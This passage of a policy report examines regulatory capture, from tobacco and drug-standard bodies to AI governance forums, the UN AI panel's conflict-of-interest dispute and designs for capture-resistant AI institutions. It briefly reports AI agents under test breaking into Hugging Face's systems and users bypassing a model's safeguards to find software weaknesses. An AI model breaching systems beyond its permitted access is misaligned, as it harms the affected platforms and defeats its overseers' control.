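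Tobacco companies cannot attend conferences of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control as observers, but a government could still include their staff in its delegation, where counts of observers would miss them. In 2018 the parties therefore agreed on measures to encourage delegations to declare that their members had no ties to the industry. Governments still choose whom to send, and some own tobacco companies.

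Institutions that exclude an industry also lose access to its knowledge. The WHO responded to this problem by helping to create a network of independent laboratories that test tobacco products. Such a network is expensive, and it was easier to build for cigarettes than it would be for a product that changes every few months.

#### Trade, labour and technical standards

After 2003 tobacco companies made their best-known challenges through investment treaties. These treaties often let a foreign company take a government to an arbitration tribunal without its home government acting for it. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay, which had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of cigarette packets and limited each brand to one version. The company's annual sales were larger than Uruguay's economy. Uruguay considered softening its rules until the foundation of the American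 billionaire Michael Bloomberg offered to help pay for its defence. Uruguay won in 2016, and the tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards its costs.

Australia faced challenges in two forums over its 2011 plain packaging law, which banned logos and brand colours on cigarette packets. Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong company so that it could sue under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, and five did, including Ukraine, which sold Australia virtually no tobacco. Tobacco companies helped pay some of their legal bills. Australia won in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020.

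The industry still got some benefit from these defeats. New Zealand announced its own plain packaging plan but waited for the challenges to Australia's law before going ahead, and its rules took effect only in 2018. A losing case may be worthwhile for a company that earns money every year a rule is delayed, and it may also frighten countries that have no rich foundation to help them.

The tobacco industry gained respectability rather than delay from its work with the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO accepted more than $15 million from Japan Tobacco International and an industry-funded foundation for projects against child labour on tobacco farms. Health campaigners argued that this breached the spirit of Article 5.3, while some tobacco-growing countries and employers wanted the money to continue. The funding agreements expired in 2018. Child labour on these farms is a real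 problem, and nobody has shown that the money changed any ILO decision.

The tobacco industry's most durable influence may be on technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the method that laboratories use to measure tar and nicotine, and industry scientists have long been prominent on the committee responsible. In the ISO test, a machine smokes the cigarette, and air drawn in through tiny holes in the filter dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover many of these holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more tar and nicotine than the machine records. EU law limits tar and nicotine as measured by the ISO method. When a Dutch public health institute tested 100 brands with the holes blocked, nearly all exceeded the limits.

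A Dutch anti-smoking group challenged the EU's use of the ISO method, partly on the basis of Article 5.3. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2022, holding that Article 5.3 is meant to stop industry interests from influencing policy but does not forbid all industry participation in making rules. A ban on industry in one forum may therefore have little effect if that forum's members adopt standards from another where the industry still takes part.

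#### Did the industry's influence fall or move?

Inside the WHO, the tobacco industry's influence almost certainly fell. It lost its access, and the tobacco convention's members later recommended measures it strongly opposed, including plain packaging, which more than 20 countries have since adopted. Elsewhere, the industry had to replace cheap, secret influence with public lawsuits, most of which it lost. The evidence does not support the view that an industry shut out of one forum keeps the same amount of influence by moving to another.

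National governments remain more open to the industry. The 2023 *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* covered 90 countries and found that interference had risen in more of them than it had fallen. Campaign groups compile the index and decide the scores, so the scores may partly reflect closer scrutiny. A 2019 study in the British Medical Journal, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, found no sign that the convention had sped up the fall in global cigarette consumption. Compared with earlier trends, consumption per adult since 2003 had been lower in rich countries but higher in poorer ones. One possible reason is that companies concentrated their marketing and lobbying where governments were weaker.

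The comparison before and after 2003 is imperfect because the industry was already using trade rules and other UN agencies before the WHO excluded it, and because smoking depends on incomes and tastes as well as policy. In October 2025 the WHO estimated that the number of tobacco users had fallen from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, but that more than 100 million people were vaping. Tobacco companies promote vapes and similar products as less harmful than cigarettes. Some health researchers agree, which makes it harder for governments to separate useful evidence from lobbying.

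### Drug approval standards

Drug companies had less need to move between forums when they could help create one. In 1989 regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States made plans for common drug-testing standards at a WHO conference open to regulators worldwide. The following year they founded the International Conference on Harmonization (ICH) as a separate body with six members: the three regulators and the associations of companies that make patented drugs in the same places. An international drug industry federation ran its secretariat.

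The arrangement was meant to reduce duplicate testing. Companies were repeating similar tests for each market, which delayed new medicines and used more animals and volunteers. The regulators needed the companies' knowledge to decide which tests were unnecessary.

But regulators also applied the standards to generic drugs, whose makers had no seat at the ICH. The companies that wanted longer patents therefore also benefited from standards that made generics more expensive after those patents expired. This does not prove capture, because national regulators, not the ICH, chose to apply the standards to generics, and there is no public evidence that these companies planned it.

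Other forums occasionally resisted the ICH. In 2003 the ICH published guidance on how companies should test whether medicines last in hot climates. Several tropical countries, including members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, considered the humidity level it assumed too low and set their own. The ICH withdrew the guidance in 2006 and left the matter to the regions and the WHO. The affected countries had their own regional body and understood the problem better than the ICH did.

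In October 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law and changed its name from "Conference" to "Council". It opened membership to more regulators, and those of Brazil, China and South Korea soon joined. The international generic drug association also became a member. Berman wrote in 2017 that the generic industry was still far from equal to the patent-drug industry, whose associations kept their founders' privileges.

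One practical result of the reform came in July 2024, when the ICH adopted a guideline on how to show that a generic tablet releases its drug into the blood in the same way as the original. Companies had often repeated these studies because countries had different requirements. With a common method, a generic maker may be able to use one study in several markets. The generic industry achieved this by joining the central forum, after a 26-year wait, rather than by starting a rival one.

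### How rules spread from one forum to another

The earlier example of five forums showed that requiring an industry to win everywhere offers much less protection when the forums' decisions are linked. In these cases the links were often strong, so an industry that shaped the original rule did not have to win again in each place that adopted it. Regulators outside the ICH copied its standards because writing their own would have been expensive. The EU wrote ISO's tobacco tests into law. Developing countries accepted American patent rules to avoid sanctions, and each country that did so in a bilateral deal had less reason to resist in the GATT talks.

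Rules that restrict an industry can also spread between institutions. In 2016, the tribunal in Uruguay's case accepted the tobacco convention as evidence that the country's measures were reasonable, so Uruguay did not have to prove their value from scratch. A year earlier, the countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership had agreed that any of them could block investment claims against its tobacco controls. Work by the WHO's members influenced both decisions, although the WHO could not have made either itself.

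A second forum was most useful to weaker states when they could bring the result back to an institution with binding rules, as they did at Doha. Statements that stayed in the human rights bodies had much less effect. Powerful states had an easier task because they could penalise refusal in whichever forum they chose.

Some countries gained from these moves without having the resources to make them themselves. India and Brazil led much of the resistance on patents, and both had unusually strong expertise in the subject. Many of the least developed countries then postponed drug patents under rules that larger developing countries had helped to win. Under the attendance argument, a small state is unrepresented if it cannot send anyone, but the presence of a larger country with similar interests may be enough. On tobacco, Uruguay had no such ally and relied on a foreign billionaire to pay its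 lawyers.

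## Who seeks influence over AI rules, and in which forums

In the patent and tobacco disputes, companies and governments moved between institutions that had mostly existed for decades. Many forums that deal with AI are just as old, but most of their AI rules date from 2019 or later, and only a few are binding. Companies are therefore seeking influence while governments are still deciding which forums will matter.

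### The forums in December 2026

The newest forums with worldwide membership belong to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, neither body makes or enforces rules. The Dialogue also admits companies, academics and campaign groups.

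The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The G7 followed in 2023 with a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and the OECD collects the companies' reports on how they apply it. Both texts are voluntary, as are the declarations from a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. Company executives attend the summits alongside ministers, and in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed their own safety commitments.

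Europe has most of the binding rules. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A voluntary code of practice sets out how makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can comply with the Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. These are also optional, but once the EU has endorsed a standard, regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

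Several governments also have institutes that test advanced models, and in 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare methods. The institutes rely heavily on companies to let them test models before release.

| Forum | What it produces | Binding? | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assessments of research | No | Some members are company employees |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | No | May take part |
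| OECD | Principles and definitions | No | Formal advisory body; seats in expert groups |
| G7 | Code of conduct | No | Report on themselves |
| AI summits | Declarations and pledges | No | Attend and sign their own pledges |
| Council of Europe | Convention | Yes, for states that ratify | Observers, but outside the drafting group |
| European Union | AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; the code is not | Lobby on the Act; helped to draft the code |
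| CEN and CENELEC | Standards that support the Act | Indirectly | Staff sit on committees |
| ISO and IEC | Global technical standards | Only if a law adopts them | Staff sit on committees |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing methods | No | Supply models for testing |

No forum has authority over the others. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that even UN bodies have clashing mandates on AI, and that they lobby governments to strengthen their own at each other's expense because donor money is shrinking.

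### What companies gained from access

The group of more than 50 experts that prepared the OECD's AI principles included employees of Microsoft, IBM and Facebook, along with officials, academics and representatives of trade unions and civil society. The OECD deliberately involves different interests, and gives business, unions and civil society a formal advisory role. The group's membership list shows that companies had access, but not whether or how they changed the principles.

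The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a stronger claim about another expert group, the 52-member body that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission in 2019. As a member, he had helped to draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. He wrote afterwards that industry dominated the group and that the final text replaced the red lines with softer "critical concerns". This is one member's account, and others may have had different reasons for the change. The guidelines were voluntary, and the EU later banned some kinds of social scoring in the AI Act.

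OpenAI's lobbying on that Act is better documented. In 2023, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties. The Act did not put such systems in that category automatically. OpenAI said it had supplied the paper at policymakers' request. Its influence on the result is hard to measure because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models.

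The EU gave companies that make general-purpose AI models extra access when it drew up its code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting and nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but these companies also had their own workshops with the lead drafters. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that civil society had much less direct contact. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It explained that these companies would have to follow the code, and promised to share minutes with the other participants.

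The companies got some of what they wanted, but privileged access evidently did not give every company a code it could accept. The third draft made it optional to assess certain risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final code, published in July 2025, still called on makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control and assistance with biological weapons. Most of the leading American developers signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

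The European standards committees fit the attendance argument better, because they are open in principle to anyone who can spare an expert for years of meetings. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent represented civil society. CEN and CENELEC describe their process as open and based on consensus, and national standards bodies, not companies, cast the votes. The EU also helps fund consumer groups and trade unions that take part.

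Those votes come after experts have settled most of the details. In October 2025, with several standards badly delayed, CEN and CENELEC let small groups of already active experts finish the slowest drafts. An organisation that could not afford to take part from the start had little chance of joining one of these groups.

Governments had more visible influence than companies in the Council of Europe talks. The United States took part in the negotiations, although it is not a member. Euractiv reported in 2023 that governments moved the drafting into a closed group at the request of the United States, because American officials did not want others to see their negotiating positions. This excluded both companies and campaigners.

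The Council of Europe's AI convention is less strict with private companies than with public authorities. Each state must address the risks that companies create, but may either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". The EU's data protection supervisor called the near-final draft a missed opportunity. The Council of Europe defends the choice as a way to accommodate different legal systems. Technology companies benefit from this choice, but no published evidence shows that they caused it.

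Companies can also gain prominence in UN forums by invitation. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, convened an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams, citing Axios, lists the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among the members.

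The ITU's annual AI for Good summit had already faced criticism for protecting companies. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab, gave a keynote speech there in 2025. She said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025) that organisers told her she could not speak unless she removed or diluted a slide linking Microsoft, Amazon and other named companies to war crimes. If no company asked them to do this, it would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it would still have spared the companies public criticism.

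### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel cannot make rules, but governments may rely on its description of the risks when they make theirs. In September 2026, a British news outlet questioned the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel had assessed.

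Some early backers of both companies also fund academic research on AI safety, so a professor may share a funder with a company but have no other connection to it. A shared donor is a weaker link than a salary, and the donor might want the company to succeed or want governments to restrain it.

The UN's acknowledgement of conflicts of interest could also mean that its safeguards worked. Experts declare their interests so that conflicts can be identified and managed, for example by keeping a member out of a discussion. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know what each member declared and what the UN did about it.

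The panel's most direct ties to industry were public from the start. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people who lead research or projects at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and several have founded AI companies. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of undue influence from technology companies when four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments had widely agreed that the panel should be free of such influence. But they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, and their resolution did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The bodies that assess research on climate change and biodiversity leave such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all member states.

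The UN relies on disclosure to guard against conflicts of interest. Under its published guidance, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and they serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to a UN press release. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary, which he considers good practice.

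But the safeguards are hard for outsiders to check. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The European Medicines Agency, unlike the panel, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses advisers' interests before meetings and reports.

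The panel's sources may be a bigger problem than its members' jobs. The panel warned in its first report that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the report relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, notes that the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, cited two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's security project. The claims could still be correct, but relying on industry for evidence in this way can lead to information capture even if no panel member has a conflict of interest.

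The panel's other work does not suggest that it favours the companies. Four days before Ahmed's article, it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents. One critical brief does not rule out influence over the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues thought that the first report gave too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to harms from existing systems, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it set its priorities.

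Bias could come from governments as well as industry. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

The EU has a stricter policy for its own scientific panel, which advises officials who enforce the AI Act. Under a regulation adopted in 2025, the panel's experts should be independent of any AI provider (European Union, 2025). One practical reason is that companies can challenge the EU's decisions in court. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* warned that they would win if the panel were not impartial. Nobody can bring a similar case against a UN report that imposes no duties.

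The same expert can also sit in several forums. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Kahl reports that Bengio also chaired an international safety report for the British government, advises a British research programme and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI institute. Bengio does not represent a company, and Kahl makes no allegation against him. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own appointment but none checks how the roles interact. If several forums rely on the same few specialists, the forums' conclusions are not independent, so one mistaken or biased view could spread to all of them.

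### Governments that host the leading companies

Companies may need to persuade far fewer institutions than the number of forums suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all based in the United States. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN deals with the effects of AI on society but has no presence where companies build, test and release it. Instead, the lasting rules are taking shape in arrangements between those companies and the governments that host them.

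The United States showed its power over these companies in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, the order followed a report, disputed by Anthropic, that users could bypass one model's safeguards and use it to find software weaknesses. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at their own discretion, without any process set out in law.

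None of the international forums could have done this. A government with so much discretion gives companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, and it can favour one company without publishing a rule that others could contest.

A host government can also carry a company's position into many forums at once. Suppose five forums that decide by consensus are each considering a rule that would make companies disclose their safety tests. A company that opposes the rule could send staff to all five, or it could persuade the United States, which has a seat in each, to block the rule everywhere. The company would then need to win over only one government, while a consumer group that supports the rule would bear the cost of attending all five meetings and have to overcome the same objection at each.

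Governments have sided with their own companies in talks on AI rules. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, while the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were lobbying for lighter regulation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. The three governments also wanted to help European companies catch up with American ones, so they may have needed little persuasion. The Act still included binding duties for these models. In 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code of practice, but the Commission published it anyway.

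Voting rules limit what a government that hosts leading AI developers can do. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel, but the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. China hosts many of the other leading developers and belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so a company that persuades the American government still has other governments to persuade.

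American officials do not always do what companies want. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that executives' calls for rules had met resistance in Washington. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that, by October, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a growing political liability.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The rules those executives wanted would restrict their own companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down improvements in AI so that work on safety could keep up. He set out principles for legislation in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, lists the main parts:

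- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside companies;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one;
- government power to block training or releases.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggested that the companies might want to protect their market position and keep out competitors.

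Other critics favour regulation but object to AI companies' influence over it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition between companies makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He thinks Amodei should have less power over the outcome. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had anticipated this charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had long argued for well-considered rules even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture.

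The plan does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because policy has not changed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for it. The plan could still become capture if Congress passed a version that favoured the leading companies over the public, so the effects of each part need to be assessed.

Large companies could more easily afford audits and resident evaluators. If these cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent of it on them, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25 per cent. If the law covered only the most powerful models, the smaller company would pay nothing until it tried to catch up with the leading companies. The cost would then protect those leaders from competition without affecting most of the industry.

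The waiting period is less obviously useful to a leading company. If one developer is four months ahead of its rival and both must wait three months after each new model, the lead stays about the same. If only the most advanced model triggers the wait, the rival can catch up by up to three months. But both companies might save money in a slower race, which competition law could prevent them from arranging privately.

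The power to block AI training could protect established companies more than any other government power, by keeping out new competitors. Stigler considered control of entry more valuable to an industry than cash. The same power could also do the most for safety, if officials used it against any dangerous model, regardless of who was developing it. Its effect would depend heavily on whether officials had to give reasons that a court could review.

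A rule can therefore serve the public and established companies at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' support did not prove the Baptists wrong, and similarly, the UN panel's finding that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities gives governments a reason to act whatever Amodei's motives are.

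Some companies also benefit when there are no strict rules. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. If their spending kept useful rules from passing, it would be closer to corrosive capture than to excluding competitors.

### Which argument fits better so far

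Evidence from AI governance supports the attendance argument somewhat more than the single-target argument, mainly because of the European standards committee. Participation there is expensive, and companies and consultancies outnumber civil society by about six to one. But this count covers one forum at one time, and nobody has shown that companies' experts changed the standards in ways that harmed the public.

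Money explains the other cases less well. Organisers invited companies to the code of practice workshops, the OECD's expert group and the ITU's commission because they wanted the companies' knowledge or support. A charity with a large travel budget would not have received the same invitations. A central AI institution that needed the same knowledge might well invite the companies too, so merging the forums would not necessarily make access more equal.

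No central AI institution exists, so researchers cannot directly test the argument that a single target is easy to capture. The nearest equivalent is the US government, where companies have concentrated their efforts. Their results so far have been mixed, partly because the industry is divided. Washington would be a better test if the leading developers and their investors united behind one bill.

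Researchers could get better evidence on at least one forum, the drafting of the EU's code. The code went through three drafts before the final version, and participants commented on them in writing. Researchers could compare what each company and campaign group requested with what the drafters changed, as Kevin Young did for the Basel Committee. The private workshops would be harder to study, since minutes may leave out the arguments that persuaded the drafters.

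## Designing AI institutions that resist capture

Governments have not yet given any international institution much power over AI, so they can still consider capture when they choose a structure. Governments and companies have not agreed on who should set safeguards, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Current proposals fall into four groups: one agency with inspection powers, a central scientific body with rules made elsewhere, several bodies that divide the work, and today's forums with better coordination.

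### One agency with inspection powers

Some proposals for a central AI institution predate most current AI rules. Cihon and colleagues cite one from 2018 for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. Newer proposals emphasise inspection more. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty under which a central body would monitor large clusters of AI chips and enforce limits on training. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). That coalition would be a central institution for its members, but the government leading it also hosts the companies.

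A company could probably capture an inspecting agency most easily through the agency's need for expertise. The agency would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and most people qualified to judge this either work for AI companies or could earn much more at one. A company could offer the agency its own tests, hire away the agency's best inspectors, or argue for narrow limits on what inspectors may examine. An agency that only counted chips and measured electricity use would be harder to influence this way, because those are easier to check than what a model can do.

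A powerful state could target the agency's leadership and budget. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and in 2002 it campaigned to remove the organisation's Director-General, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while he believed they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under inspection. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

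Powerful states could also weaken the agency before it exists. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many states join an institution and how strict its rules are. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Negotiators of an AI agency would have even more reason to make such concessions, because inspections would achieve little without the United States and China.

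Companies could also benefit from slow negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues warn that while governments negotiate, the actors already developing AI can make their own practices the norm.

### A central scientific body

The UN's scientific panel on AI follows a different model, in which experts assess the evidence and governments make any rules elsewhere. It cannot approve a product or grant an exemption, so a company has less to gain from influencing it than from influencing a regulator. But the panel's influence may grow. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the Dialogue's co-chairs use the panel's work to guide their plans for the next meeting. If they do, a company that influenced the panel's choice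 of topics could also influence what governments discuss.

The company could do this without a seat on the panel, by publishing research on the risks it prefers to talk about and withholding data on the others. The dispute over the panel's sources showed how much the panel already depends on evidence from developers.

States can influence a panel's report more directly if they must approve the text. Governments help choose the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. When governments negotiated the AI panel, developing countries wanted a say in its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, but rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government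 influence.

Speed makes the AI panel more vulnerable to capture by companies. The IPCC spends six or seven years on each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. The AI panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs that receive less scrutiny. A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, but a faster one gives outsiders less time to notice that most of the evidence on a question came from one company.

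### Separate bodies for assessment, standards and verification

A third option is to give different tasks to different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) outlines four bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to widen access to the technology, and one to research safety. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an international research centre for advanced AI, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a broader body in which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

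Whether this division protects the public depends on how the bodies' work fits together. Suppose industry has an independent 0.3 chance of capturing each of three bodies, which assess risks, write standards and verify compliance. If each body can act only on the work of the one before it, capturing any one of them may be enough to weaken regulation. A biased assessment leads to a weak standard, and honest inspectors can then only confirm that companies meet it. If one capture is enough, industry's chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is more than twice its chance against a single body.

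Now suppose each body can investigate on its own initiative and publish a warning that governments must answer. Industry then has to silence all three, and its chance of success falls to 0.3³, or about 0.03. The verification body should therefore be free to report that a standard is too weak, and the scientific body should be able to see inspection results. Canada separated crash investigation from aviation regulation for a similar reason.

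A company trying to influence three such bodies would look for something they share, such as a small group of experts or a common supplier of testing tools. A powerful state might be able to influence all three through its delegations. It could also leave two of them alone and underfund the third, probably the verification body.

### Existing forums with better coordination

Governments currently favour the option that requires the least change. In September 2026, all the G20 members backed an American-led preference for using existing regulators over creating new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The meeting's text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), opens with AI's benefits for productivity, competitiveness and science.

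The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to go further on safety when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
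- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. The announcement does not name a new international body.

A company could seek influence over the compact early, while the institute is still drafting it. The institute relies partly on companies for access to unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis in the days before the announcement and planned to speak to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Those talks are unsurprising because the companies know most about the risks, but campaign groups would need similar access to balance them. A powerful state can wait longer, because the G20's consensus rule lets it block or weaken the final text.

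Better coordination can also increase the risk of capture. As the earlier five-forum example showed, industry can win in every forum far more easily when the forums' decisions are linked. If the OECD, the G7 and the AI institutes all adopt one British draft, they will avoid contradictory rules, but a company will need to influence only that draft. Forums could reduce this risk by sharing information about incidents and test results while reaching their own conclusions.

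Adding participants does not always prevent capture. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* warns that an initiative can seem to include many perspectives when several participants are promoting the same position. It adds that large companies and governments look for other forums, or withdraw into exclusive ones, when an initiative cannot enforce anything.

### How the WHO separates business from charities

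Many safeguards work under any of these structures, and the WHO has combined several in one policy. Industry pressure gave it good reason to. Besides the tobacco industry's campaign, Berman describes how an alliance of food companies, including Coca-Cola, Nestlé and McDonald's, tried to influence recommendations on sugar. The WHO's older rules had classed both trade associations and charities as non-governmental organisations.

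In 2016 the WHO's members adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which divides outside bodies into non-governmental organisations, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. Trade associations count as private sector entities, and so does a charity or research institute if business has enough influence over its decisions, for example through funding or board seats. If soft drink companies set up a nutrition institute, the WHO should look at who funds and runs it before deciding how to treat it.

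The category determines what a body may do. Companies may not lend staff to the WHO and generally may not fund a project if they have a direct commercial interest in its result. The WHO bans engagement with the tobacco industry and arms makers. Other business associations can still attend its meetings if they qualify for "official relations" with the WHO.

Berman welcomes the distinction between types of outside body but questions how effective such frameworks can be without enforcement. She thinks transparency could partly make up for its absence. The WHO planned a public online register with "high level descriptions" of its dealings with each body, and the European Union runs a similar register of groups that have contact with the European Parliament and Commission. A high-level description may show that a company met officials about sugar but not what it asked for. To detect influence,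 outsiders would also need the company's written proposals and the officials' successive drafts.

The framework has other gaps. It covers only the WHO's own dealings with companies, so a government can still put company employees in its delegation. Companies can also give money indirectly through the WHO Foundation, a separate charity that began raising funds for the WHO's work in 2020. The foundation can accept gifts from food companies that the WHO itself must treat with particular caution.

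An AI institution would find it harder to sort participants into these categories. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs one of the largest AI businesses. Many universities and safety groups receive money or free computing from AI companies, or share donors with them. A test based on who controls an organisation's decisions would work better than one based on its legal form, but someone would have to investigate each case.

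### Safeguards for money, people and rules

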